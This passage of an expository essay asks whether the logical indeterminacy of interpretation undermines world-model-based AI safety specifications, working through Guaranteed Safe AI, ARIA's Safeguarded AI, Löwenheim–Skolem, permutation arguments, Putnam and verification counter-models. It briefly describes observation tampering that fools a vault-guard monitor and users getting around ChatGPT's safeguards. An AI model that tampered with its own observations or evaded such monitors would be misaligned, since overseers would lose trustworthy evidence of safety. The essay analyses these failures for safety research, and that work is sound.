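# Is logical indeterminacy of interpretation the real obstacle for AI safety specifications based on world models?

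## What is a world-model-based safety specification, and how is one interpreted?

A world-model-based safety specification is a formal statement of which effects an AI system may have on its environment, expressed in the vocabulary of a world model. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect that environment. Engineers can use the two to try to prove that the system meets the specification, much as control engineers already prove that a drone stays inside a safe region. Such a proof covers every situation the world model allows, whereas a test covers only the situations tried.

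A proof is a manipulation of symbols, and it applies to a real machine only if the symbols refer to the right things and the world model is true of those things. Some philosophers of language have argued that no set of formal sentences can determine what its symbols refer to. Engineers mostly worry that the world model will be wrong or that someone will fool the sensors. To judge between these worries, we need to know what such a specification consists of and at which points in its construction anyone assigns meanings to its symbols.

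### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They criticize current practice because testing can miss serious failures. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand.

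Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by controlling the doors and alarms and watching through a camera. This setting is used in work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what it knows even when a human observer would believe something else. The world model would describe where the diamond may go, what thieves may do, and what the camera picks up when a door opens or an alarm sounds. The safety specification might require that, with probability at least 0.999, the diamond is in the vault on every day of the year. The verifier checks whether the guard's policy, its rule for choosing actions, meets that requirement given the world model. Its output may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation grows.

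An appendix to the paper gives the formal definitions. Let S be a set of world states, A a set of actions and O a set of observations. A policy π maps each history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model is a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), which takes the present state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. It returns a set to allow for Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can assign a probability. A specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range.

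These definitions do not refer to the actual vault. ψ takes m as its argument, so the guarantee holds relative to the world model and is only as reliable as that model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a way to account for it. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then anyone who has proved a policy safe for n steps should assign a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ to its being safe in reality. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000. They also suggest monitoring the running system and switching to a trustworthy backup when observations contradict the world model's predictions.

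One objection is that the world is too complex to model. Proponents of world-model-based specifications reply that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair comparison with rival methods, but it gives no reason to think that the explicit beliefs are true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

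The British research agency ARIA has funded this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which ARIA (2025) priced at £59 million. The programme set out to build a "gatekeeper" for other AI systems from a formal world model, safety specifications and machine-learning components. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview, Dalrymple explained that the agency had dropped the machine-learning strand because he expected general frontier models to acquire many of the needed skills anyway. The money went to a broader verification toolkit. Ammann argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans must audit. A proof checker can certify that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that "diamond" means diamond or that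 the walls are as thick as the world model represents them.

### Two scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models from 0 to 5 and kinds of specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if implemented successfully. They do not consider feasibility in the ranking.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | None |
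| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges, going by intuition and preference |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test against human-made models | Natural-language text that a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal specifications of limited, tractable properties |
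| 4 | Formally verified sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Logic at the top level, with neural components that represent "learned bindings" of human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | None; the specification quantifies over all possible worlds | Compositional specifications whose parts AI systems write and humans audit |
| 6 | (no such level) | Hand-written specifications of comprehensive properties, at substantial effort |
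| 7 | (no such level) | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

Verifiers have their own scale, from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read). According to the paper, strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

Interpretation becomes an explicit issue at specification level 4. Concepts such as harm are hard to define by hand, so the specification keeps its logical structure but uses neural networks to define the difficult terms. In the vault example, the top line would still read "with probability at least 0.999, the diamond is in the vault on every day", but a trained classifier, called a learned predicate, would decide which states count as "the diamond is in the vault". This classifier is a definite mathematical function that accepts some inputs and rejects the rest. The paper describes a binding to "real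 physical states", but the network receives only numbers, from a sensor or from the world model's simulation. Its output can track a real diamond only as well as those numbers do.

World-model level 5 uses no world model, so there is nothing to get wrong about the environment, which is presumably why it is the top level. But a specification at this level must hold in all possible worlds, and "the diamond stays in the vault" does not, since in some of them an earthquake splits the floor. Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model one can verify only relations between a system's inputs and its outputs. A guard that never sends the unlock signal without the right credential could meet a specification about those relations, whatever the world is like.

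Even here something needs a reading. On one natural way of making "all possible worlds" precise, the specification ranges over every function m on a given set of states S. That covers every way in which one state might follow another. It leaves S itself in place, along with somebody's earlier decision about which members of S are states with the diamond in the vault. (The authors' own usage is loose at this point: elsewhere they speak of modelling one's sensors at level 5.)

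### A formal language and its structures

A formal language is a set of symbols with rules for combining them into sentences. The vault example needs only the names d, v and c and a two-place predicate In. "The diamond is in the vault" becomes In(d, v), which on its own is just a string of symbols, neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* describes an interpretation as the added information that makes such a string express something true or false. A structure provides that information by specifying a domain of objects, assigning an object to each name, and assigning a set of pairs of objects to the predicate. A structure satisfies a sentence when the sentence is true under that interpretation.

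The intended interpretation is the structure whose domain contains the diamond, the vault and the camera. The letter d names the diamond, v the vault and c the camera, and In(x, y) holds when x is inside y. This structure satisfies In(d, v) today and will stop satisfying it if a thief takes the diamond tonight.

The domain could instead contain the guard's monitor, the bright patch on its screen and the cable behind it. If d names the patch, v the monitor and c the cable, and In means "appears on", the same sentence is true whenever the screen shows the patch. The domain could also be the numbers 0, 1 and 2, with d as 0, v as 1, c as 2 and In as "is less than". In(d, v) is then always true, whether or not there are burglars. Logicians call a misreading that makes a sentence true an unintended model of that sentence. This sense of "model" is unrelated to world models.

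The letters in In(d, v) are only a reminder to the human reader, and nothing in the formula picks out the first of these structures. Adding more sentences helps up to a point. For example, an axiom that nothing is inside two different things would rule out the numbers, because 0 is less than both 1 and 2. Each added sentence can narrow the class of structures that satisfy the whole set, but it only adds another relation among symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Moritz Pasch observed in 1882 that the axioms of geometry relate the concepts of point and line to each other but do not specify what "point" and "line" mean.

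A world model in Dalrymple and colleagues' sense is a function on a set S of states, so a sentence like In(d, v) gets its meaning in two layers. In the inner layer, someone stipulates, as exactly as they like, which states in S make the sentence true, for instance those in which the diamond's coordinates fall between the vault's walls. The outer layer connects states in S to arrangements of matter in a building. The verifier works only with the inner layer. Disputes about what a specification refers to are nearly always about the outer layer.

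### From the stone to the verdict

We can follow the sentence through a working system, starting with a stone on a plinth. Light from the stone reaches the camera, which turns it into a stream of frames, each a grid of numbers. These steps are purely causal and involve no interpretation. An engineer first assigns meaning by declaring that the stream is the world model's observation variable. This declaration assumes that the frames come from a lens with a clear view of the plinth.

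Software then compresses the frames into an internal representation, an estimate of the current state. If engineers built the state space by hand, they gave each coordinate a meaning, so that three of the numbers might be the diamond's position in metres. If a network learned the representation, training fixed how its numbers respond to inputs, but nobody wrote down what any of them stands for. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a research programme aimed at this gap, in which agents learn a predictive model and build a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can reason over. It also cites methods for measuring the abstraction's error. A small error is good evidence that the abstraction tracks the dynamics, but someone must still decide which abstract state to call "diamond in vault".

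The predicate In can be written by hand or learned. A hand-written In checks whether the coordinates lie within bounds, so its meaning comes from the meaning of those coordinates. If In is learned, its meaning, if it has one, comes from labels. The people who mark examples "in" or "not in" are thinking of a vault and understand the English words, but training gives the network only the pattern of yes and no answers. A run-time monitor then applies the predicate to the state estimated from the camera, and the verifier applies it to the future states that the world model predicts.

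The result is a number, say 0.9995, and the system passes. Mathematically, this result is a fact about π and m. To treat it as an assurance about the diamond, a person has to interpret the predicate as being about the coordinates, the coordinates as describing what the camera frames show, and the frames as showing the diamond. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens before taking the diamond, the frames can stay the same, and so can the estimate, the predicate's output and the number.

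### No fact, or not enough evidence

The remark that nobody knows what "diamond" refers to in such a system can express two different complaints.

One is underdetermination, where there is a fact but the available evidence does not settle it. In the photograph example, the camera feed is compatible with the stone being there or not, and someone could find out by opening the vault. Predicates raise the same problem. If every training image of a diamond in the vault also showed a certain sparkle, we can't tell from the labels whether the network responds to diamonds or to sparkle, but we could find out by testing it on a glass replica with the same sparkle.

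The other is indeterminacy, where there is no fact about which interpretation is right. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued for it with the case of a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The translator writes down "rabbit", but a rival writes "undetached rabbit part". Both translations fit everything the speaker assents to or dissents from, because whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's scepticism as "not epistemological but constitutive", meaning that there is no determinate reference to discover. In the vault, the rival to "diamond" would be "undetached diamond part", and opening the door would give no evidence for one over the other.

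Asking whether more data would help is an unreliable way to tell underdetermination from indeterminacy. Dalrymple and colleagues report that most data sources cannot uniquely identify a person's reward function (a numerical summary of what the person wants), even with infinite data. If the person really has such a function, this is still underdetermination, even though more data from the same source won't resolve it. If the person has none, it is indeterminacy, but the mathematics of the data looks the same.

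Some indeterminacy is ordinary. A diamond balanced on the vault's threshold is neither clearly inside nor clearly outside, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that "harm" also has edge cases, where people disagree about whether anyone was harmed. Engineers can set a precise boundary for such cases, or count them all as violations to be safe. Quine makes a much broader claim, that there is indeterminacy even in clear cases, such as when the rabbit is in full view.

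### Two diagnoses

According to the logical diagnosis, the fundamental problem with formal safety specifications is that they cannot determine their own interpretation. This view derives from Quine and Putnam, who were both writing about language in general. Putnam used the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which shows that a theory in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") with an infinite model also has models of other infinite sizes. He argued from it that even an ideal theory could not determine what its words refer to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* explains. On this view, a proof that the guard keeps In(d, v) true is a proof about symbols, and adding a camera or a set of labels only adds more material to interpret. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related argument, that optimising toward any formal statement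 of human values cannot by itself give robust alignment. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a blog post, describes a scenario in which human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's internal categories. Both concern something missing, either a formula that captures a value or a counterpart to a human concept, whereas the logical diagnosis is that a specification has many interpretations and nothing to choose between them.

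According to the engineering diagnosis, people interpret specifications well enough through world models, sensors and training, and guarantees fail for more ordinary reasons. One is mis-modelling, where the world model is false of the environment even when read exactly as intended. The other is observation tampering, where someone changes what the sensors or overseers see without bringing about the state those observations should indicate. Dalrymple and colleagues lean towards this diagnosis. The objection they answer at length is that world models are inaccurate, and their remedies are explicit uncertainty and run-time monitoring. Ammann, who emphasises auditing assumptions and checking incoming observations against the mathematical model, leans the same way. Critics of formal verification who doubt that anyone can model the relevant parts of the world accurately enough also lean this way,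 as does most work on eliciting latent knowledge, though these groups disagree sharply about whether the problem can be solved.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address both diagnoses. They propose a system that estimates the probability of natural-language statements, with a guardrail that withholds an output when the predicted harm is too high. Their safety result is relative to what the system should believe given its data and prior assumptions. They say that whether those beliefs recognise the real hazards is a separate question. On interpretation, they explicitly assume that the trained system does not confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data warrant it. They concede that skill with language does not guarantee this, but they expect it to help that each statement must cohere with paraphrases,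 translations and measurements, and they suggest tests that would catch a failure. They therefore treat a wrong reading as a case of underdetermination, an error that evidence could expose. A reader of Quine would object that the rival interpretations that matter are those that pass every such test.

Proponents of the logical diagnosis and the engineering diagnosis seldom address each other. The logical diagnosis comes from mathematical logic and the philosophy of language, where a rival reading counts even if no possible observation could distinguish it from the intended one. The engineering diagnosis comes from control theory, software verification and machine learning, where an error counts when something breaks. When the two sides use the same terms, the result is mostly confusion. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues call the neural components at specification level 4 "uninterpreted",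 apparently meaning that nobody has worked out what goes on inside them, whereas logicians call a symbol uninterpreted when nobody has yet assigned it a meaning.

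## What do the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem and the permutation argument prove?

The claim that formal sentences never fix their own interpretation draws on two results in mathematical logic: the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems, which are about how many objects a structure contains, and the permutation argument, which is about the object each symbol refers to. Both are proved, but they hold under different conditions, and neither leads to a conclusion about reference without an added philosophical premise.

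### Structures of other sizes

The Löwenheim–Skolem theorems apply to first-order languages, in which every sentence is finitely long and "all" and "some" range over the objects in the domain, not over sets of those objects. They also require an infinite domain. An infinite set is countable if one can list its members as first, second, third and so on. Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that the fractions are countable, that the real numbers (all the points on a line) are not, and that some infinite sets are larger still.

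Let M be an infinite structure for a first-order language with countably many symbols, which covers any language that people can write down.

- **Downward theorem.** M has a countable part that satisfies exactly the same sentences as M. Every symbol keeps its meaning, restricted to the smaller domain.
- **Upward theorem.** For every infinite size larger than M's, M has an extension of that size that satisfies exactly the same sentences.

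A first-order theory with an infinite model therefore has models of every infinite size. This is Löwenheim–Skolem nonuniqueness.

The proof of the downward theorem collects witnesses. Let M be the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order, and start with only 0 and 1. In M, some positive number multiplied by itself gives 1 + 1, so we add √2. In the same way, we add one such y for every true statement of the form "there is a y such that ..." about numbers we already have. There are countably many formulas and countably many finite lists of collected numbers to put into them, so each round adds at most countably many witnesses. After countably many rounds, the collection is still countable. Whenever a statement of this form about collected numbers is true in M, the collection now contains a witness for it. Working up from short formulas to long ones, we can then show that the collection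 and M satisfy the same sentences.

With a suitable choice of witnesses, this example produces the real algebraic numbers, which are the real solutions of polynomial equations with integer coefficients. Removing π and the other non-algebraic numbers from the reals doesn't change the truth value of any first-order sentence about addition, multiplication and order.

In 1922 the logician Thoralf Skolem pointed out a strange consequence of the theorem for set theory. Cantor's result that the real numbers are uncountable is a theorem of standard set theory. Yet if set theory has a model, it has a countable one, and Cantor's theorem is true there as well. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, explains why this is no contradiction. According to Cantor's theorem, there is no relation that pairs off the real numbers with the whole numbers. In the countable model, "there is" covers only the relations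 in that model, so the theorem is true there even though a pairing exists outside it.

### Nonstandard numbers

The upward theorem is proved using compactness, the fact that a set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite subset of it does. Compactness follows from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a contradiction can be proved from any set that has no model. Because proofs are finite, that proof uses only finitely many of the sentences, so those sentences have no model either.

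Suppose we take every true first-order sentence about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with addition and multiplication, then add a new name k and the infinitely many sentences k > 0, k > 1, k > 2 and so on. Any finite part of this enlarged set contains only finitely many of the inequalities. If the last of them is k > 1,000,000, the ordinary numbers satisfy that part when k names 1,000,001. By compactness, some structure satisfies the whole set. In that structure, k names a nonstandard number, which is larger than every ordinary number.

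Every ordinary number except 0 has a predecessor. This is a first-order truth, so the structure that contains k also contains k − 1, k − 2 and so on without end, along with k + 1 and 2k. Adding a true first-order axiom about the ordinary numbers cannot exclude these elements, because the set of sentences already contained all such truths. Requiring a countable domain does not exclude them either, since the downward theorem provides a countable structure that still contains k. If a specification counts time steps using first-order arithmetic, its axioms allow a step numbered k.

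The same device proves the upward theorem. To reach a given infinite size, we introduce that many new names and, for each pair of them, a sentence to the effect that the two name different things. Any finite part of this set mentions finitely many names, and M has enough objects to go round. Compactness then gives a structure at least as large as we wanted, and a general version of the downward theorem trims it to the exact size. (For the new structure to contain a copy of M, we also add a name for each member of M and every first-order truth about those members.)

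The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem doesn't apply to finite structures. A first-order sentence can require that there be four different objects and that everything be one of them, so every structure that satisfies it has exactly four objects. If the vocabulary is finite, a single sentence can also describe all the relations among the four. Finite domains are common in engineering. A world model that stores the diamond's position as three 64-bit numbers has a finite set of positions, and a theory of those positions that specifies how many there are has no models of any other size.

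### Same pattern, different objects

The permutation argument works even for finite domains. Let M be any structure with domain D, and let π be a bijection from D to itself, which is a rule that sends each object in D to an object in D so that every object has exactly one object sent to it. We build a new structure Mπ on the same domain by applying π to the interpretation of each symbol in M.

- If a name refers to x in M, it refers to π(x) in Mπ.
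- If a relation symbol holds of x₁, ..., xₙ in M, it holds of π(x₁), ..., π(xₙ) in Mπ, and it holds of nothing else.

Every sentence has the same truth value in Mπ as in M. We prove this by showing that a formula is true of objects a₁, ..., aₙ in M exactly when it is true of π(a₁), ..., π(aₙ) in Mπ. For the simplest formulas, such as On(x, y), this holds by the definition of Mπ. For x = y, it holds because π never sends two different objects to the same object. If it holds for two formulas, it also holds for their negations and for their combinations with "and" and "or". For "there is a y such that ...", if b is a witness in M, then π(b) is a witness in Mπ. Conversely, any witness in Mπ is π(b) for some b, because π sends some object to each object in D, and that b is a witness in M. "All" means "there is no exception", so the previous cases cover it. A complete sentence leaves no objects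 unspecified, so it is true in both structures or false in both.

Suppose a diamond and a jewelled egg sit on a shelf, and a camera films the diamond. Let π send the diamond to the egg, the egg to the camera, the camera to the shelf and the shelf to the diamond.

| Symbol | Intended interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| d | the diamond | the egg |
| e | the egg | the camera |
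| c | the camera | the shelf |
| s | the shelf | the diamond |
| Stone | diamond | egg |
| On | ⟨diamond, shelf⟩, ⟨egg, shelf⟩ | ⟨egg, diamond⟩, ⟨camera, diamond⟩ |
| Films | ⟨camera, diamond⟩ | ⟨shelf, egg⟩ |

On(d, s) is true on the intended interpretation because the diamond is on the shelf, and true on the permuted interpretation because the pair ⟨egg, diamond⟩ belongs to the permuted On. On(c, s) is false on both interpretations. "Something films every stone" and "exactly two things are on s" are true on both.

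Under the permuted interpretation, On stands for the relation that x bears to y when the object that π sends to x rests on the object that π sends to y. The pair ⟨egg, diamond⟩ can therefore belong to this relation even though no egg in the room rests on a diamond. The relation is awkward but definite, and which pairs belong to it changes as objects move. If a thief lifts the diamond off the shelf, the intended On loses the pair ⟨diamond, shelf⟩ and the permuted On loses ⟨egg, diamond⟩, so On(d, s) becomes false under both interpretations at the same time.

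There are 24 bijections of four objects. Since each object here has a name, each bijection gives a different interpretation, so the intended one has 23 alternatives. An added axiom could rule out reading In as "is less than" among the numbers 0, 1 and 2, but no axiom can rule out any of these 23. Button makes the general point in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*. A structure and its permuted versions are isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one matching of their objects preserves all names and relations, so no added sentence of the language can be true in one and false in another. He requires only that the original structure be non-trivial, which means roughly that it has at least two objects and some name or relation that a permutation would change.

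The bijection can also map the domain onto a set of entirely different objects. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reinterprets a small theory about three sprinters by replacing the runners with the numbers 3, 4 and 5.

Stronger languages exclude some Löwenheim–Skolem rivals, since these exist only because first-order sentences have limited expressive power. For instance, if we allow infinitely long sentences, we can write that every number is 0 or 1 or 2 and so on, which excludes k. Second-order logic, which also quantifies over sets of objects, can exclude k too on its standard reading, but it cannot exclude permuted interpretations, because π maps sets along with their members. Adding probabilities does not exclude them either. If the world model gives the diamond a 0.999 chance of staying on the shelf, we can apply π to the probability distribution as well, and the permuted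 sentence also has probability 0.999.

The permutation argument is therefore much more relevant to safety specifications than the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. Moving to a finite domain or a richer logic can remove Löwenheim–Skolem nonuniqueness, but it leaves all 23 rival readings of the shelf in place.

### Newman's objection

A permutation preserves the number of objects and the structure of the relations among them. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the unperceived physical world. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that we would then know hardly anything about it.

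The mathematician Max Newman used Russell's own definition, which says that two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that related members always correspond to related members. One of his examples is a society of four people, A, B, C and D, in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers. Four dots on a circle, each joined to its two neighbours, have the same structure.

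The relation that links the diamond with the egg, the egg with the camera, the camera with the shelf and the shelf with the diamond arranges these four things exactly like the four acquaintances. It counts as a relation because in logic a relation is just a set of pairs. In general, we can carry any pattern onto any collection with the right number of members along a bijection. Newman concluded that asserting only that the world has a certain structure under some relation or other tells us nothing about the world except how many objects it contains.

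One might protest that an arbitrary list of pairs is not a real relation. Newman anticipated this with an example of four events named a, α, β and γ. Suppose we want a relation that links a with each of the other three and holds nowhere else. We need not resort to a list, because "denoted by letters of different alphabets" describes just that relation. It is a silly relation, but it is more than a list. Russell's defender would now have to insist that the world's structure comes from an important relation, and Newman thought it absurd to make importance one of the basic qualities of the world. (David Lewis later defended a similar idea in his answer to Putnam, by dividing classes into natural and arbitrary ones, as van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, reports.)

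Russell conceded at once. In April 1928 he wrote to Newman that his own statements about structure were "either false or trivial" (letter reprinted in Grattan-Guinness 2012, *Logic, Topology and Physics*). He added that he had never really meant that we know only structure, because he had always assumed that the physical world was continuous in space and time with what we perceive.

That assumption matters a great deal. Newman's objection applies to the view that we know only structure, and he thought Russell could escape it by admitting that we directly understand at least one relation, which he called causal proximity. To see how much fixing one relation helps, suppose that in the shelf example something outside the formal theory fixes On as the relation of resting on. A permuted interpretation then survives only if π maps each of the true pairs, ⟨diamond, shelf⟩ and ⟨egg, shelf⟩, to itself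 or to the other. The shelf must stay where it is because it is the only thing with anything on it, and the camera must stay because it is the only thing in neither pair. That leaves one of the original 23 rivals, the one that swaps the diamond and the egg. If something outside the theory also fixes Stone, that rules out the last rival.

Indeterminacy of this kind is therefore easy to reduce once any of the vocabulary has a fixed meaning. The claim that logical indeterminacy is the real obstacle depends on the premise that nothing can fix the meaning of even one relation, and neither the permutation theorem nor Newman's argument proves that premise.

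### From the theorems to Putnam's conclusion

Hilary Putnam tried to supply what was missing. He argued against metaphysical realism, the view that the world consists of a fixed totality of mind-independent objects and that a theory is true if it corresponds to them. On this view, even a theory that passed every conceivable test might be false, for instance because we are all brains in a vat. In *Realism and Reason* (1977), Putnam argued that this supposition makes no sense, and he expanded the argument in 1980. The steps below follow his two papers and the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem*.

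| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| There is an ideal theory T. It is consistent, agrees with every observation, and has every other virtue we could want, such as simplicity. | Assumption |
| We can write T in first-order logic. | Assumption |
| The world has infinitely many pieces, and T implies that there are infinitely many things. | Assumption |
| T has a model of the same size as the world. | Theorem (completeness and Löwenheim–Skolem) |
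| We can match the objects in that model one-to-one with pieces of the world and carry the relations across. T is then true of the world, under the resulting interpretation. | Theorem (the construction that Newman used) |
| This interpretation respects all our observations and all our theoretical requirements. | Partly a theorem, given an account of what observation fixes |
| Nothing except observations and theoretical requirements could make an interpretation the intended one. | Philosophy |
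| So T is true on an intended interpretation, and an ideal theory cannot be false. | Follows from the steps above |

Putnam's argument does not need the assumption that the world has infinitely many pieces. In a footnote, he handles a world of N pieces by assuming that T allows for exactly N things and choosing a model with N objects, which does not require the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. The argument uses the theorem only to make the model the same size as the world. Its conclusion comes from carrying the model's relations over to the world, which is as easy with four objects as with infinitely many.

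The step about observation needs a more careful argument than the 1977 paper gives, and the 1980 paper partly provides one. There Putnam assumes a set of observable things and events, generous enough to include borderline cases, a stock of observational terms such as "red" and "touches", and a record of which terms truly apply to which observable things. He then takes any model of T, replaces its stand-ins for observable things with the things themselves, and adjusts the relations to match. The observational terms now apply correctly to everything on the record. Given these assumptions, the construction is a piece of mathematics. It does not fix what theoretical terms such as "electron" refer to.

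The result depends heavily on what the record includes. Later in the same paper Putnam limits it to sense data, the sensations we have when we look at things, and then even "cat" and "dog" vary from one acceptable interpretation to another. Similarly, if the record for a guarded diamond covers macroscopic objects, it includes whether the diamond is touching the shelf, and no acceptable reinterpretation can alter that. But suppose the record covers only camera frames, and a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph in front of the lens. A theory on which the diamond is still there can then agree with the entire record, and Putnam's construction provides an interpretation that makes the theory true.

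Permuting the intended interpretation preserves every truth value, so once the diamond is gone, "the diamond is on the shelf" is false on all 24 readings. Putnam's argument from an ideal theory, by contrast, starts from the theory rather than the facts, so a sentence that is false on the intended reading can be true on another. Button similarly notes that the completeness theorem produces an unintended model from a given theory, while the permutation theorem produces one from a given model, so anyone who believes there is an intended structure has to accept that there are permuted ones.

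The philosopher Timothy Bays has argued that a realist can resist Putnam's use of the mathematics. Putnam needs a stronger theory to prove that a theory has an unintended model, and the realist can either reject the stronger theory or accept it and care only about the stronger theory's own unintended models. Button replies that a realist who believes her theory is true must also believe it is consistent, and very weak mathematics is enough to prove that a consistent first-order theory has a countable model. The permutation theorem needs even less, since one can prove it without assuming that any infinite set exists. Button agrees with Bays about a separate argument in the 1980 paper, which concerns an extra axiom of set theory. Putnam's proof there fails as written because he applies the downward theorem to a collection too large to be a set, but his main arguments do not depend on it.

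The remaining premise is that only observations and theoretical requirements could single out the intended interpretation. No theorem supports it. Putnam defends it mainly by dismissing the alternatives. He considers it bad science to posit a special mental power of grasping objects, and he replies to the suggestion that causes fix reference that a theory of causes is just more theory. Most philosophers who resist the argument reject this premise, and anyone who thinks that cameras and training data give a specification its meaning must reject it too.

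Putnam took the argument to refute metaphysical realism, and in particular the idea that a language could have a complete use but still lack an interpretation. He did not conclude that words fail to refer. He wrote, "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can," and he thought that use does fix it, once we explain understanding in terms of how we verify sentences. He considers an interpretation that swaps cats with dogs and adjusts every other predicate to compensate, and he calls it unintended because we do not intend "cat" to refer to dogs. By the same reasoning, the reading on which d names the egg is unintended because the engineers who wrote the specification use d for the diamond. Anyone who relies on Putnam to defend the logical diagnosis has to accept his premise about what could fix an interpretation but reject the conclusion he drew from it.

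## Can an unintended interpretation make a proved guarantee fail?

Even if Putnam's premise is right and nothing singles out the intended interpretation of a safety specification, that would not make a proof of the specification unreliable. A correct proof establishes its conclusion under every interpretation that makes its premises true. If the intended interpretation is one of these, the guarantee holds under it, however many others exist. This is the strongest technical argument against treating logical indeterminacy as the real obstacle.

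### What a proof covers

Let T be the set of sentences that describe the vault and its guard, and let "safe" be the sentence the engineers want to prove. A proof is a finite list of sentences ending in "safe", each of which belongs to T or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. The rules are sound, meaning that they never lead from true sentences to a false one in any structure. For instance, we may infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B", because no choice of meanings for the symbols makes the first two true and "B" false. Every sentence in the proof, including "safe", is therefore true in every structure that satisfies T, whether or not the engineers intended that structure. The proof does not apply to structures that do not satisfy T.

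Extra structures can get in the way, however. If "safe" is true in the intended structure but false in another structure that satisfies T, then by soundness T cannot prove it. (By Gödel's completeness theorem, this is the only obstacle, because any sentence that is true in every structure satisfying T has a proof from T.)

Suppose the engineers write In(t) for "the diamond is in the vault at step t". Their T contains some basic facts about counting, such as that every step except 0 comes right after exactly one other step, and two facts about the vault:

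- In(0).
- For every t, if In(t), then In(t + 1).

They want to prove that In(t) holds for every t. This is true if the steps are 0, 1, 2 and so on, but it does not follow from T. It fails in a structure where the ordinary steps are followed by nonstandard steps ..., k − 1, k, k + 1, ..., and In holds only at the ordinary steps, so the diamond is out at step k. The first fact is true in this structure because 0 is ordinary. The second is true because the step after an ordinary step is also ordinary, and because it places no condition on what follows a step at which the diamond is out.

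The real vault never reaches a step k, and its guard works as well as before. The engineers can still prove In(1), In(2) and so on up to any particular step by applying the second fact repeatedly. They lack only a proof of the general statement, which they can get by adding an induction axiom that if In holds at 0 and carries over from each step to the next, it holds at every step. The structure above violates this axiom, so it no longer satisfies T, and the proof is immediate. Other structures with a step k remain, so the theory still doesn't determine what its time steps are, but the guarantee holds because the diamond is in the vault at step k in all of them.

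### Infinite counter-models in software verification

*An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack* (Elad, Padon and Shoham, 2023) studies the same problem in the verification of real protocols and programs. Its running example is the Echo Machine, which reads a value, echoes it, and echoes it again on request in later rounds. It is safe if all the values it echoes are the same.

They encoded the rounds as abstract objects with a linear order and a first round called "start". Whole numbers would have been more natural, but current solvers get stuck on formulas that combine them with quantifiers and undefined functions. The machine has two moves. If it has echoed nothing at start, it may echo any value there. In a round where it has echoed nothing, it may echo a value that it echoed in an earlier round.

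To prove safety, one looks for an inductive invariant, a property that holds at the beginning and that every move preserves. Safety alone is not inductive, so Elad and colleagues added a second condition, that any value echoed after start was also echoed in an earlier round. This is enough if the rounds are whole numbers, because tracing a value back through earlier rounds eventually leads to start.

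In first-order logic, the chain of earlier echoes can go back forever. For example, start can be followed by infinitely many rounds with no earliest one. Suppose the machine has echoed the value v₁ in all of these rounds and nothing at start. Every echo then has an earlier echo behind it, so both conditions hold. But the machine can now make its first kind of move and echo a different value, v₀, at start, which violates safety. A real Echo Machine could never reach this state, but it satisfies the axioms and so blocks the proof. Elad and colleagues ruled it out by adding an induction axiom, under which every value the machine has echoed has an earliest round. Existing solvers then completed the proof.

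It is hard for an engineer to find out that such a structure is to blame. Elad and Shoham (2026) explain in *Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property* that every valid formula has a finite proof, but an invalid one may have only infinite counter-models, and a tool can search for these forever. Elad, Padon and Shoham built a tool, FEST, that gives some infinite structures a finite description. For the Echo Machine, one node represents start and another represents a copy of all the integers up to 0, which supplies the endless descent. Checking a formula against this description reduces to a problem in integer arithmetic with addition and order, which an algorithm can always decide.

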